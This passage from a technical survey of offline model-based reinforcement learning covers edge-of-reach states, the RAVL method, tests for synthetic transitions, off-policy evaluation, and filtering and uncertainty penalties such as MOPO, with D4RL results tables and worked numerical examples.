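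The multi-step version did better partly because it avoids hallucinated values and partly because its updates spread information about rewards faster. The single-step backward version also avoids those values, yet it did worse than Q-learning in Puddleworld, where information about rewards has to travel a long way. Bootstrapping from simulated states does not always harm learning. ROMI's backward rollouts make a one-step learner do this whenever they run for more than one step, yet they raised scores in the D4RL mazes.

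### Perfect dynamics, worse policies

The models in both of these studies made mistakes, whereas Sims and colleagues asked what happens in offline learning when the model makes none. They examined the usual procedure, which trains the agent on recorded data and on short rollouts of k steps that start from recorded states. Methods such as MOPO and MOBILE also apply a penalty wherever several learned dynamics models disagree.

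Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator and changed nothing else. With the true dynamics there is no disagreement, so every such penalty is zero and the methods become the same algorithm. One set of runs therefore represents them all. The table compares these runs with MOBILE, the strongest of the methods, and with RAVL, the remedy Sims and colleagues propose.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Any penalty method, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
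|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
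| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

With perfect predictions, the penalty methods lost more than half of their average score. On five of the nine datasets they fell below 20.

Replacing the learned model with accurate dynamics removed both the model's errors and the penalty, so the poor results don't show that accuracy itself is harmful. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, the learned model also led to poor policies and exploding values when used without the penalty. The penalty had evidently been protecting the learner from something other than dynamics error.

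### States that no transition leaves

Sims and colleagues traced the failure to edge-of-reach states, which a rollout can reach only on its last step, whatever policy it follows.

Suppose the recorded positions of the cart run from 0 to 1, a push moves it by at most 0.25, and rollouts last two steps. The cart can reach at most 1.25 after one step and 1.50 after two, so positions between 1.25 and 1.50 appear only at the end of a rollout. The data may contain the transition (1.20, 0.25, r, 1.45), whose target uses the estimated value of position 1.45, but no transition starts there, so the learner never updates that estimate.

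More rollouts don't help, because each one stops at the same limit. The agent never tries an action from position 1.45, so it can't learn that position's value. This resembles the problem of untried actions, except that the network has no data for any action in the final state.

Discounting barely reduces the error. If the value of the last state, at step k, is wrong by ε, the state at step t receives an error of γᵏ⁻ᵗε. With γ = 0.99 and k = 5, 96 percent of the error reaches the state after the first step. Maximization then produces overestimates even when the errors go in both directions, as it does for untried actions. The policy also moves towards the overestimated states, so new rollouts end there more often and more targets include the false values.

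The data rule out the possibility that estimated values exploded because the policy had found places where the learned model predicts rewards that are too high. The estimates rose above 10¹⁰, which at γ = 0.99 would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step. Rewards in the rollouts averaged 4.89 on HalfCheetah's medium data, compared with 5.01 under the true dynamics. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, both averages were 3.96.

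### Correcting 0.4 percent of the states

To test the explanation directly, Sims and colleagues built a small environment where the state is a point on a plane and the action is added to it (s' = s + a). Rollouts used these true dynamics, started inside a square, and lasted 10 steps, compared with 30 for a full episode.

Returns rose for about the first 25 training epochs. The policy then began to move toward state-action pairs not yet observed, and after about 160 epochs it was reaching edge-of-reach states. From then on, its values grew without limit. The final policy moved toward an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the rewards.

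Sims and colleagues then repeated the training, except that they supplied the correct value whenever the learner needed one for an edge-of-reach state. This affected only 0.4 percent of the states in training, yet the values stayed stable and the agent learned a good policy.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between coverage and scores, because the intervention changed only the suspected cause. As in the worked example, a tiny share of false values was enough to ruin the policy. But the environment was very simple, and the correct values are available only to someone who has already solved the task.

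### RAVL

Reach-Aware Value Learning, or RAVL, replaces the correct values with cautious ones. It trains N value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates in every target:

Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ min Qᵢ(s', π(s'))

The target uses the lowest of the N networks' estimates. In states where the networks have trained, their estimates are similar, so the lowest is close to the average. In edge-of-reach states, each network extrapolates differently, and the lowest can be far below the average. If three networks estimate 48, 50 and 52 for a familiar state, the target uses 48 instead of the average, 50. If they estimate 20, 90 and 160 for an edge-of-reach state, it uses 20 instead of 90. RAVL also has a term that keeps the networks from becoming too similar. In the toy world, the networks' estimates differed far more for edge-of-reach states than for others, and RAVL worked about as well as supplying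 the correct values.

The formula comes from EDAC, which applies it to recorded data, where it penalizes actions that the behavior policy would not have chosen. In RAVL, the current policy chooses the actions in the rollouts, so the networks are trained on those actions and the penalty falls mainly on states that the training data covers poorly. The policy can then move further from the behavior policy. This helped on HalfCheetah's medium data, where RAVL scored 78.7 and EDAC 65.9, but on Hopper's medium data RAVL scored 90.6 and EDAC 101.6.

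With a learned model, RAVL averages 77.3 over twelve locomotion datasets, below MOBILE's 80.0 and above EDAC's 76.0. Its advantage is that it still works when the dynamics are exact. On image-based tasks it averaged 37.6, compared with 35.5 for the method it builds on, a difference well within the variation between runs. Those experiments also used the usual dynamics penalty, which was kept because it improved performance.

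Sims and colleagues argue that earlier penalties worked by accident, because dynamics models disagree most in regions far from the recorded data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. But the match is loose, since the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value networks was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets.

### Missing coverage compared with dynamics error

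The table's RAVL columns give a rough estimate of how much dynamics error matters on D4RL. RAVL keeps edge-of-reach states under control, and replacing its learned model with the true one raised its average score only from 93.8 to 96.0. Switching the other methods to the true dynamics also removed their penalty, and they lost 58 points. The 2-point difference is approximate because Sims and colleagues retuned one of RAVL's settings for the true dynamics, but it is far smaller than the 58-point loss. On these datasets, missing coverage seems to do much more harm than dynamics error.

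Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, reached a compatible result by using longer rollouts instead of lowering value estimates. Longer rollouts reduce the weight of the bootstrapped value, which at γ = 0.99 is 0.53 after 64 steps and 0.006 after 512. Their method, NEUBAY, has no penalty for uncertainty, but it ends a rollout when its dynamics models disagree too much. With rollouts that routinely lasted 64 to 512 steps, it matched leading pessimistic methods across 33 datasets, while versions with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values. However, model errors compound over long rollouts, and NEUBAY assumes that the rule for ending an episode is known. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the same tradeoff between bias from frequent bootstrapping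 and accumulated model error.

The ranking can reverse where the dynamics are harder to learn. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) ran a similar swap with MBPO, whose agent keeps collecting real data, and used one-step rollouts to rule out compounding error. In six tasks from the OpenAI Gym collection, MBPO learned faster than SAC, the same algorithm without synthetic data. In six of fifteen tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which runs on the same physics engine, MBPO never improved on a random policy. When the task was to make a simulated humanoid stand, even a small share of synthetic data severely reduced returns.

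When the simulator replaced the learned model, MBPO began to improve in tasks where it had failed completely. Dynamics and reward errors were therefore a major cause of these failures, but not the only one, because MBPO still didn't consistently learn faster than SAC in four of the six tasks tested this way. The benefit of a perfect model doesn't contradict the edge-of-reach result, because MBPO has no uncertainty penalty to lose and its agent can visit a doubtful state and correct its value. MBPO's value estimates were also mostly too low, the opposite of the edge-of-reach pattern.

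In their later analysis, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found a fault besides the badly scaled rewards. MBPO's model predicts the change in state, as FaST's does, and for the humanoid this made its predictions much more uncertain. Predicting the next state directly and rescaling each output let MBPO beat SAC in five of seven tasks where it had previously failed, though neither change was enough alone. The best choice evidently depends on the robot, since predicting the change in state works well on D4RL.

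A close match between synthetic and recorded transitions doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will stay in states where its value estimates are reliable. In *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025) plotted transitions for Hopper's medium-expert task. The synthetic data of MOPO and MOBILE overlapped closely with the recorded data, but the trained policies still entered unfamiliar states in the real environment.

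### Do independently generated tuples have the same problem?

Sims and colleagues studied rollouts cut off after k steps. Their experiments did not test tuple generators such as SynthER, so applying the result to those generators is an inference. It rests on their condition that, in any dataset used for Q-learning, each next state must either end the episode or resemble states from which other transitions start. Complete recorded trajectories largely meet this condition, but a set of independently generated tuples may not, because the generator can output a next state unlike any state from which a transition in the dataset starts.

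In recorded trajectories, almost every next state is also the starting state of the following transition. If the generator reproduces the distributions of starting states and next states well, most synthetic next states should have synthetic starting states nearby, and the value network can generalize between them. The risk of having no starting state nearby is greatest for next states that the generator invents and for datasets filtered after generation. A filter can keep a transition into a region while discarding every transition that starts there.

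A fixed synthetic dataset should also be safer in that the policy can't change how often overestimated states appear in it. In the rollout procedure, the policy steers new rollouts towards such states and so adds more of them to the data. A generator that produces new data for the current policy, as policy-guided diffusion does, could restore part of that feedback loop.

The experiments on SynthER, GTA and FaST described earlier compare dynamics error and final scores, which doesn't establish what caused a bad score. FaST's failures on medium-expert data, for instance, could reflect misranked actions instead of poor coverage. Two tests that these experiments did not include would examine the cause directly. One would correct the values of next states that lie far from every starting state in a set of diffusion-generated transitions, then train the learner again. The other would keep the generated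 states and actions but replace the outcomes with the simulator's.

The closest recent evidence comes from *Generative Support Realignment for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which generates transitions for a target environment and varies how far they extend beyond the recorded data. Moderate expansion generally outperformed simpler augmentation, but larger expansion could reduce the gain, which is consistent with a tradeoff between coverage and generation error. However, performance was fairly stable over a wide range of settings, and the test can't separate the effects of coverage and error because expansion changes both.

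Some newer systems restrict how synthetic data reaches the learner. According to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), WorldSample controls which generated transitions enter robot training. *Generating Critic-Guided Synthetic Experience in Latent World Models* (2026) instead trains the critic offline and then freezes it, so a false next state can't corrupt the critic's values. The actor learns from generated states and actions, but generated rewards and next states never enter its loss directly. A false next state can still mislead the actor in a longer rollout, because it becomes the starting state of the next transition.

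## Testing synthetic transitions before and after training

In the worked example, false records ruined the policy although they made up only 0.15 percent of the data. Most simple tests would miss so few errors. Comparing single columns or correlations reveals wrong ranges and missing kinds of behavior, but it can miss a wrong relationship between action and outcome, as it did for the cart with random pushes. Testing p(s' | s, a) requires examining whole transitions.

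### Telling real transitions from synthetic ones

A two-sample classifier is a network that learns to tell real transitions from synthetic ones. The user trains it on equal numbers of both and measures its accuracy on transitions it has not seen. If the two distributions are identical, the expected accuracy is 50 percent. If they differ, the best possible accuracy is

½ + ½ TV

where TV is the total variation between the distributions of real and synthetic tuples.

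An actual classifier may fall well short of this limit. In correct cart data, s' − s − a is always 0. When the pushes are random, its standard deviation is about 0.14. Logistic regression on the raw columns would learn nothing from this difference, because every column has the same average in both datasets. A network that can compute the size of s' − s − a would separate the two almost perfectly. An accuracy near 50 percent can therefore mean that the generator is good or the classifier is weak. To find out which, the user can plant known errors by swapping the next states of some similar real transitions, then check whether a classifier of the same design detects them.

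Overall accuracy is a poor guide to rare errors, even if the classifier is perfect. In the worked example, TV is 0.0015, so the best possible accuracy is 50.075 percent, and distinguishing that from chance would take about 1.8 million test transitions. Among the risky transitions alone, TV is 0.15, the best possible accuracy is 57.5 percent, and about 180 test transitions are enough. Computing accuracy separately for different actions and regions therefore helps, as does reading the records that the classifier most confidently labels as synthetic.

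High accuracy does not prove that the data are harmful. If a generator puts the cart at 0.7001 instead of 0.7000, a strong classifier can recognize every synthetic transition, yet the learned values will be almost right. Accuracy also rises when a method such as GTA deliberately changes the states and actions, even if every outcome is correct. A second classifier that sees only s and a can remove this effect. If each classifier outputs the log-odds that a record is real, then

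log-odds(s, a, r, s', d) − log-odds(s, a) = log [p(r, s', d | s, a) / p̂(r, s', d | s, a)]

where p̂ is the generator's distribution. A strongly negative difference marks an outcome that the generator produces more often than the environment does. The formula needs real examples of similar state-action pairs. Where there are none, the classifiers can recognize that the pair is unfamiliar but have no basis for judging its outcome.

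### Dynamics error and novelty

A simulator allows a direct test. The user puts it in the generated state s, applies the generated action a and compares the result with the generated s':

dynamics error = (1/N) Σ ‖f*(s, a) − s'‖²

Here f* is the simulator's next state and N is the number of synthetic transitions. *GTA* normalizes the states first and applies the formula to one million of its five million transitions. The formula assumes deterministic dynamics. If outcomes vary by chance, even a perfect generator has an error of twice their variance.

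The test requires a simulator that can start from any state, because a real robot can't start in the middle of a fall with specified joint velocities. Anyone who has such a simulator can use it to collect more real transitions, so the test is useful for comparing generators in research but rarely available to someone who needs synthetic data.

Real transitions should go through the same test to show how much error is normal. When *GTA* added a tiny amount of noise to recorded states, the dynamics error was close to zero on HalfCheetah but between 0.016 and 0.026 on Walker2d. One likely cause is that Walker2d clips large joint velocities in its observations, so restarting the simulator from an observation doesn't exactly restore the original state.

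An average can also hide rare, serious errors. If states B and C in the worked example are one unit apart, the false records add only 0.0015 to the dynamics error. GTA's samples for HalfCheetah's medium data had an error of 0.0085, but training on them still improved the policy.

A generator can get a low error by copying its training data, so Lu and colleagues also measured novelty, the distance from a generated transition to the nearest recorded one. They trained SynthER on 15 percent of Walker2d's medium-replay data and compared its samples with recorded transitions with added noise at a scale of 0.1. SynthER's samples were generally further from the data and matched the simulator's next states and rewards much better, even far from any training record. This is good evidence that SynthER learned something about the dynamics. But the 15 percent was a random sample of the whole dataset,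 so many of the distant samples may have filled gaps between recorded transitions within the region the full dataset covers.

*GTA* also tested noise, but with a standard deviation of only 0.0003. The table shows averages over nine locomotion datasets.

| Synthetic data | Dynamics error (× 0.01) | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL | MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 76.9 | 78.6 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| small noise | 0.70 | 77.2 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 81.7 |
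| SynthER | 1.56 | 78.6 | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.8 |
| GTA | 1.38 | 84.6 | 85.3 | 86.1 | 85.9 |

Copies of the data with small noise added had the lowest dynamics error on all nine datasets, but training TD3+BC on GTA's data gave the highest score on all nine. Accuracy alone didn't help because the noisy copies contained almost nothing new.

Novelty scores should also be compared with a baseline. A recorded state moved by 0.0003 should score near zero, but on HalfCheetah's medium data the noisy copies scored 1.39, compared with 1.41 for SynthER and 1.58 for GTA. The comparison set probably left out the original records. If so, 1.39 is roughly the distance between neighboring real records, and SynthER's samples were hardly more novel than new real data would have been.

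Prediction errors in some parts of the state also matter more than errors in others. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tested 55 models of a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve state variables affect the task, while the rest describe things like a wandering distractor. The same planner used each model to choose its moves. The planner's success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with the model's total prediction error, but −0.84 with the error on the six relevant variables. With two models whose total errors differed by 1 percent, the planner had success rates of 97 and 37 percent.

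The measure weights each variable by how much a change in it alters the optimal value, which an offline user doesn't know. Estimating the weights from a learned model did not work well. But in a test of 24 models, giving the six relevant variables equal weight predicted success as well as the exact weights did, so an expert may only need to name the variables that matter. The planner had access to the true rewards and optimal values, so these results don't cover the errors that bootstrapping adds. Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar average errors could be biased on rare events that decided the outcome.

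### Substitutes for a simulator

The closest substitute is a set of real transitions held out from the generator's training. If the generator has a separate next-state model, the user can give it the held-out states and actions and measure the error in the predicted s'. With a joint diffusion model, the user can fix s and a by inpainting and generate the rest, although this only approximates the model's conditional distribution. The held-out set should consist of complete episodes, because consecutive states are so similar that a random split would leave near-copies of the test transitions in the training data.

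The error should be measured on the change in state, s' − s, because the error in the next state s' barely differs between a good model and a weaker one. When *FaST* averaged seven networks on Hopper instead of using one, the explained variance rose by almost 5 percentage points for s' − s but by only 0.2 points for s'.

Held-out transitions measure the model's accuracy only on actions that the behavior policy took. They also don't measure how a next-state model performs on synthetic inputs.

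To check the synthetic transitions, the user can train several one-step networks on real data and compare their average prediction with each generated s'. The user chooses a threshold for the difference using held-out real data. Suppose 1 percent of the held-out transitions and 6 percent of the synthetic ones exceed it. Then the networks' ordinary errors don't explain about 5 percent of the synthetic transitions. This assumes that the networks are accurate where the generator produces samples. Disagreement among the networks makes that assumption doubtful, but agreement doesn't confirm it. For example, all of Park and Lee's models predicted that the AntMaze robot could pass through a wall. Giving the networks a different architecture from the generator's reduces the errors they share with it, but not those caused by a gap in the data.

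Physical rules can still work far from the data, because they don't depend on it. A position should change by roughly the velocity times the time step, and a torque can't exceed the motor's limit. The cart's move from 0.20 to 0.55 fails because no push exceeds 0.25. FaST's states and actions always pass simple range checks, so rules that connect several variables test it better. But rules detect only the kinds of violations that someone thought to check for. If a wall is missing from the map, a map-based check won't detect paths that go through that wall.

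Rewards and termination flags often follow known formulas. In D4RL's locomotion tasks, the user can apply the simulator's termination rule to each generated s' and compare the result with the generated flag. Real terminal records need separate treatment because, according to *FaST*, their s' is recorded after the simulator resets.

Comparing the overall share of terminations is a much weaker test. Terminations are so rare in Walker2d's expert data that a sample of 100,000 will usually contain none, whether or not the generator handles falls correctly. FaST passes this test because it forces the share of terminations to match the data, as it does with the share of positive rewards in Maze2D.

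If there is no formula for the reward, a model fitted to real rewards can replace it, but that model also extrapolates outside the data. On HalfCheetah's medium data, TD3+BC scored about 58 with both GTA's generated rewards and a reward model's predictions. The two sets of rewards may have been similar, or TD3+BC may not have been sensitive to the difference.

The average reward is an even weaker check. *Expert or not?* (2025), which looks for ways to judge an offline dataset without fully training agents, treats it as the simplest measure of quality and argues that better ones are necessary. It can be misleading with steered data because the generator also produces the rewards. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, the rewards GTA generated had a correlation of 0.99 with the return requested from it, but the environment might not give the same rewards.

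### Copying and missing starting states

To check for copying, the user measures the distance from each synthetic transition and each held-out real transition to its nearest training transition. If many synthetic transitions are much closer than the held-out ones, the generator is probably reproducing its training data. If many are much further away, it is producing transitions unlike the training data. The result depends on how the user scales the variables. Distance alone can't show whether the outcomes are right, and a false s' may change it only slightly.

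The same method can find next states whose values the learner would never train. For each non-terminal s', the user measures the distance to the nearest starting state in the training set. Unusually large distances suggest an edge-of-reach problem. A small distance doesn't guarantee an accurate value, because the dataset may still lack the right actions in the nearby state.

Copies of training transitions don't give the learner false outcomes, but they add no information and can expose private records. In *PrivORL*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested for such leaks with a membership inference attack, in which someone with access to the generator tries to determine whether a particular record was in its training data. Their privacy-protected diffusion model resisted the attack better than an unprotected version.

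The model also satisfies differential privacy, which limits how much one record can affect the output. For any two datasets D and D' that differ in one record, and any set O of possible outputs,

P(output from D is in O) ≤ e^ε P(output from D' is in O) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. The factor e^ε is 2.7 at ε = 1 but about 22,000 at ε = 10. Agents trained on the synthetic transitions averaged 51.9 in Maze2D at ε = 1 and 69.3 at ε = 10, so the stronger guarantee lowered the score by about a quarter. An attack or a distance check can find a leak but can't rule one out, whereas this bound holds against any attacker. The "record" can be a transition or a whole trajectory. Protecting single transitions isn't enough for a patient who contributed a complete course of treatment.

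### Return and its sources of variation

The most relevant test of synthetic data is the trained policy's return in the real environment, but the result can vary widely. Three papers measured how SynthER affected TD3+BC on Hopper's medium-replay data. Lu and colleagues reported a drop from 64.4 to 53.4, *FaST* reported almost no change (62.4 and 62.1), and *GTA* reported a rise from 65.7 to 78.8.

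Some of this variation comes from the generator's random seed and some from the learner's. *FaST* trained three agents on each of its three generated datasets and reports the standard deviation of the three dataset averages. If σ_g is the standard deviation due to the generator and σ_t the one due to training, the variance of these averages is

σ_g² + σ_t²/3

On Hopper's medium-replay data with TD3+BC, the reported standard deviation for FaST's samples was 11.5. For agents trained on the real data, the standard deviation between training runs was 6.1. If training varies as much with synthetic data, it contributes 6.1/√3, or about 3.5, which leaves about 11 for σ_g, the generator's contribution. Most of the uncertainty would then come from the generator, and training more agents on a single generated dataset would not reveal it. This estimate is rough because it rests on only three datasets.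 Assuming a normal distribution, the 95 percent confidence interval for a standard deviation measured from three datasets runs from about half to six times the measured value.

### A gain from random data

A reliable gain in return still doesn't prove that the synthetic data are accurate. *Pre-Training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) first trained networks to predict the next state in sequences from random Markov chains, whose transition probabilities were unrelated to the locomotion tasks. The networks then trained on D4RL data as usual. The experiment covered twelve locomotion datasets with 20 seeds each and included CQL and Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from past states and a desired return.

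| Pre-training data | CQL | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 78.0 | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia text | | 69.9 |
| independent random states | 83.7 | 71.3 |
| random chain with 100 states | 84.9 | 73.6 |

The gains are as large as many of those reported for synthetic transitions, although the random data contain no information about the task. Even pre-training on independent random states, which have no dynamics to learn, produced most of CQL's improvement. The paper suggests that pre-training makes later optimization smoother.

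The random data never entered a Bellman update, so the result doesn't show that false transitions are harmless in one. About 70 percent of CQL's gain came from two medium-expert datasets on which its baseline was weak. Without pre-training, CQL scored 35.9 on HalfCheetah and 59.3 on Hopper, while *GTA* reports 95.9 and 104.4 for the same algorithm on those datasets.

A test of synthetic transitions should therefore include a placebo, such as the same transitions with their next states shuffled. If the learner does equally well with the placebo, accurate dynamics can't explain the gain. Every run in the comparison should also use the same number of training updates.

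### Estimating return without the environment

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from data that another policy collected. One method, importance sampling, weights the return Gᵢ of each of n recorded episodes by wᵢ, the product of importance weights introduced with policy-guided diffusion:

estimate = (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ

The estimate is correct on average if the behavior policy's probabilities are known and positive for every action the target policy might take. But the products vary so much that a few episodes can dominate the estimate. If the policy always outputs a single continuous action, as TD3+BC's does, almost every recorded episode has a weight of zero.

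Fitted Q evaluation instead learns the value of a fixed policy from recorded transitions:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ(1 − d) Q(s', π(s'))

Fitted Q evaluation does not maximize over actions, but its update may still need the value of an action that the data do not contain. It should use real transitions that the generator has not seen. In the worked example, running it on the synthetic data would reproduce the false value of 13.5 for the risky policy. On the real data, where every risky transition leads to C, it would give the correct value of 0.

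Using these estimates to choose among many policies adds an upward bias to the chosen policy's estimate, just as best-of-10 selection favors actions whose values are overestimated. A separate set of episodes can give a less biased estimate for that policy.

Another option is to run the policy in a learned model. According to *Physical AI*, errors in the transition model and in whatever scores the outcomes then affect the evaluation. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two such models with real robot trials on three tasks and found that both tended to make the tasks look easier than they were. *Physical AI* reports the opposite error in Ctrl-World, a video model for robots, which agreed with real results on whether policies followed instructions but underestimated how well they carried them out.

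Many studies report the correlation between predicted and real scores, but a model that adds 20 points to every policy's real score would still have a perfect correlation. *Beckmann World Models* (2026) therefore also measured absolute error. It compared seven policies on PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, using 300 paired trials per policy. On a scale from 0 to 1, its model's average error was 0.010, compared with 0.020 for the released version of another model, DriftWorld, and 0.031 for a locally trained version.

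High accuracy on one task may not carry over to another. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested six models on two tasks for a real robot, sweeping trash and collecting clothes, with four versions of the policy per task. Which model was most accurate depended on the task and on whether the test concerned the type of failure or the stage at which it occurred. Correlations across only four policies are also weak evidence, because with independent, normally distributed scores, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

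### An order of tests without a simulator

A user who has only recorded data could proceed as follows:

1. Before training the generator, set aside complete episodes in two groups, one for checking transitions and one for evaluating policies.
2. Run every check on the first group to see how often real transitions fail it.
3. Apply the physical rules to the synthetic transitions, and recompute rewards and termination flags wherever a formula exists. If failures are clearly more common than in real data, fix the generator before going further.
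4. Measure the distance to the nearest training transition to look for copying, and the distance from each non-terminal next state to the nearest starting state.
5. Compare the generated changes in state with the predictions of separately trained networks. Break the errors down by action and region, and inspect the largest ones.
6. Train the two classifiers, confirm that they can find planted errors, and examine the transitions they flag most strongly.
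7. Train agents on the real data, the synthetic data and a placebo. Use at least three generator seeds and three training seeds for each generator.
8. Estimate each policy's return on the second group of episodes, preferably with more than one method. Compare the result with the critic's own value estimate and with the behavior policy's recorded return.

In the last step, if the critic's estimate is far above the estimate from real episodes, the critic may be overestimating, as in the worked example. If the evaluation methods disagree or depend on a handful of episodes, the recorded data can't show whether the new policy is better. Finding out then requires a small, supervised trial in the real environment.

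## Filtering, weighting and pessimism as safeguards

When a test flags a generated transition as doubtful, the learner can drop it, draw it less often, or lower its reward or value. Other safeguards keep the generated data close to the recorded data or reserve part of every batch for real transitions.

### Dropping doubtful transitions

A filter estimates the error of each generated transition or trajectory and discards the worst. In the worked example, 150 of 1,000 risky records falsely led to the valuable state B. A filter that removed only 44 of these false records and missed the other 106 would still bring their share below one in nine, and the agent would return to the safe action.

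But a filter can't remove errors that it shares with the generator. If it catches none of the false records and drops 5 percent of the correct ones, the false share rises from 15 to 15.7 percent. The two can share errors when they learned from the same data. For example, a filter that compared the predictions of Park and Lee's models would have kept their paths through walls.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used the generator to filter its own output. Their system, LaMA-DT, generates trajectories for several related tasks with a small language model that also receives a written description of each task. The model's weights stay frozen, and small add-on modules called adapters learn six jobs, such as predicting the next state, reconstructing a trajectory backwards and describing it in words.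 LaMA-DT generates four candidate trajectories from each recorded starting state and action. Each adapter gives every candidate a log-likelihood, and LaMA-DT keeps the candidate with the highest average.

The table shows the effect on Cheetah-dir, where the HalfCheetah robot has to run in a given direction. State divergence is the KL divergence between generated and real states. The dynamics error was measured afterwards with the simulator, which was not used for filtering.

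| Synthetic data | Dynamics error | State divergence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| unfiltered | 0.0089 | 0.42 | 883.1 |
| filtered | 0.0031 | 0.18 | 937.8 |

The filter added 54.7 points of return, while the unfiltered trajectories had added only about 12 over real data alone. But LaMA-DT trains a Decision Transformer, which imitates actions and makes no Bellman updates. False next states never entered a value target, so the result doesn't show how much the filter would help TD3+BC or IQL.

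Keeping the best of four also means keeping a bad one when all four are bad. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.4 to 0.8, the return fell to 874.9, about the same as without synthetic data.

Ranking by likelihood can also remove rare but real outcomes. Suppose a push fails 10 percent of the time, and success always gets the higher likelihood. If the filter keeps the most likely of four candidates, it keeps a failure only when all four fail, which happens once in 10,000 times. The learner would then train on data in which the push almost always works.

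### Dynamics first, then return

*Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* presents CEDGE, a method that filters in two stages. The available data are a million transitions from a source environment but only 5,000 from the target environment, where gravity or friction is different. A diffusion model learns from the source data, and guidance adapts the trajectories it generates to the target.

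The first stage ranks trajectories by the sum over their steps of

log p_source(s' | s, a) − log p_target(s' | s, a)

A low sum means the outcomes fit the target environment better than they fit the source. CEDGE estimates the sum with two classifiers, as in the outcome test described earlier, and keeps the 10 percent with the lowest sums. The second stage keeps the half of these with the highest predicted return, which reduces a million generated transitions to 50,000. FaST's top-20-percent filter, by contrast, ranks transitions only by estimated advantage and does not check their outcomes.

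Filtering determined whether the synthetic data helped or hurt IQL on the eight HalfCheetah tasks. IQL averaged 40.5 with the 5,000 target transitions alone, 38.0 with all the synthetic data added and 46.7 with only the filtered data added. Over all 32 gravity and friction tasks, CEDGE averaged 47.0 and its strongest competitor, *MOBODY* (2025), 44.6. MOBODY uses one-step models and penalizes uncertain rewards instead of filtering trajectories, but the two methods differ in too many ways for these scores to show whether filtering works better than penalties.

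The classifiers train on only 5,000 target transitions, or about five full HalfCheetah episodes. With gravity halved, IQL scored 45.0 on source data alone but 2.5 with CEDGE's filtered data and 2.1 with its unfiltered data. The same diffusion model scored 49.8 when CEDGE used it to plan actions directly, so it could evidently produce useful behavior there. The failure must come from the selection, the reward labels or the training on the resulting data, and filtering alone did not fix it.

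### Drawing doubtful transitions less often

Weighting keeps every transition but changes how often the learner draws it. *Puzzle it Out* (2026), a paper on offline learning with several agents, predicts each next state and reward in two ways and uses the difference to measure uncertainty. During training, the learner draws synthetic transitions with low uncertainty more often and draws real ones uniformly.

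Down-weighting corrects a value only if false records lose more weight than true ones. If all risky records in the worked example get a quarter of their weight, 15 percent of them still lead to B, and a table of values converges to the same wrong answer. If only the false records lose weight, their effective share falls to 4.2 percent and the error becomes harmless. The measure of uncertainty therefore has to depend on the outcome as well as on the state and action.

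Even the first kind of weighting can help TD3+BC, whose cloning term favors the more common actions.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

*MOPO* (2020) introduced a penalty that many later methods adapted. It trains several one-step dynamics networks and replaces the predicted reward with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u measures the uncertainty of the prediction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The aim is to make the model's value estimates too low instead of too high. From the derivation of the simulation lemma, this holds for a policy with true value V if the rewards are right and, for every state and action,

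λu(s, a) ≥ γ |E_P̂[V] − E_P[V]|

Let U(π) be the discounted sum of u that a policy π collects in the model. If the condition holds for every policy, the policy with the highest penalized return in the model has a true return of at least V(π) − 2λU(π) for every π. The learned policy can therefore be only slightly worse than a good policy that stays in well-known regions, but the learner may miss a better policy elsewhere.

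*Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that the condition depends on values in the true environment, so nobody can check it offline. MOPO therefore uses a heuristic in place of the true error.

To see how λ matters, suppose the safe action in the worked example has an uncertainty of 0.1 and the risky one has an uncertainty of 4. Suppose there is also a new action that is really worth 12 in total and has an uncertainty of 2. The safe action repeats forever, so at γ = 0.9 its discounted penalties add up to λ.

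| λ | Safe | Risky | New | Choice | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 13.5 | 12 | risky | 0 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 11.5 | 11 | risky | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 | new | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.5 | 6 | safe | 10 |

A weak penalty leaves the false action ranked first, while a strong one also rules out the best action. If the networks all made the same mistake and u were near zero for the risky action, no value of λ would help.

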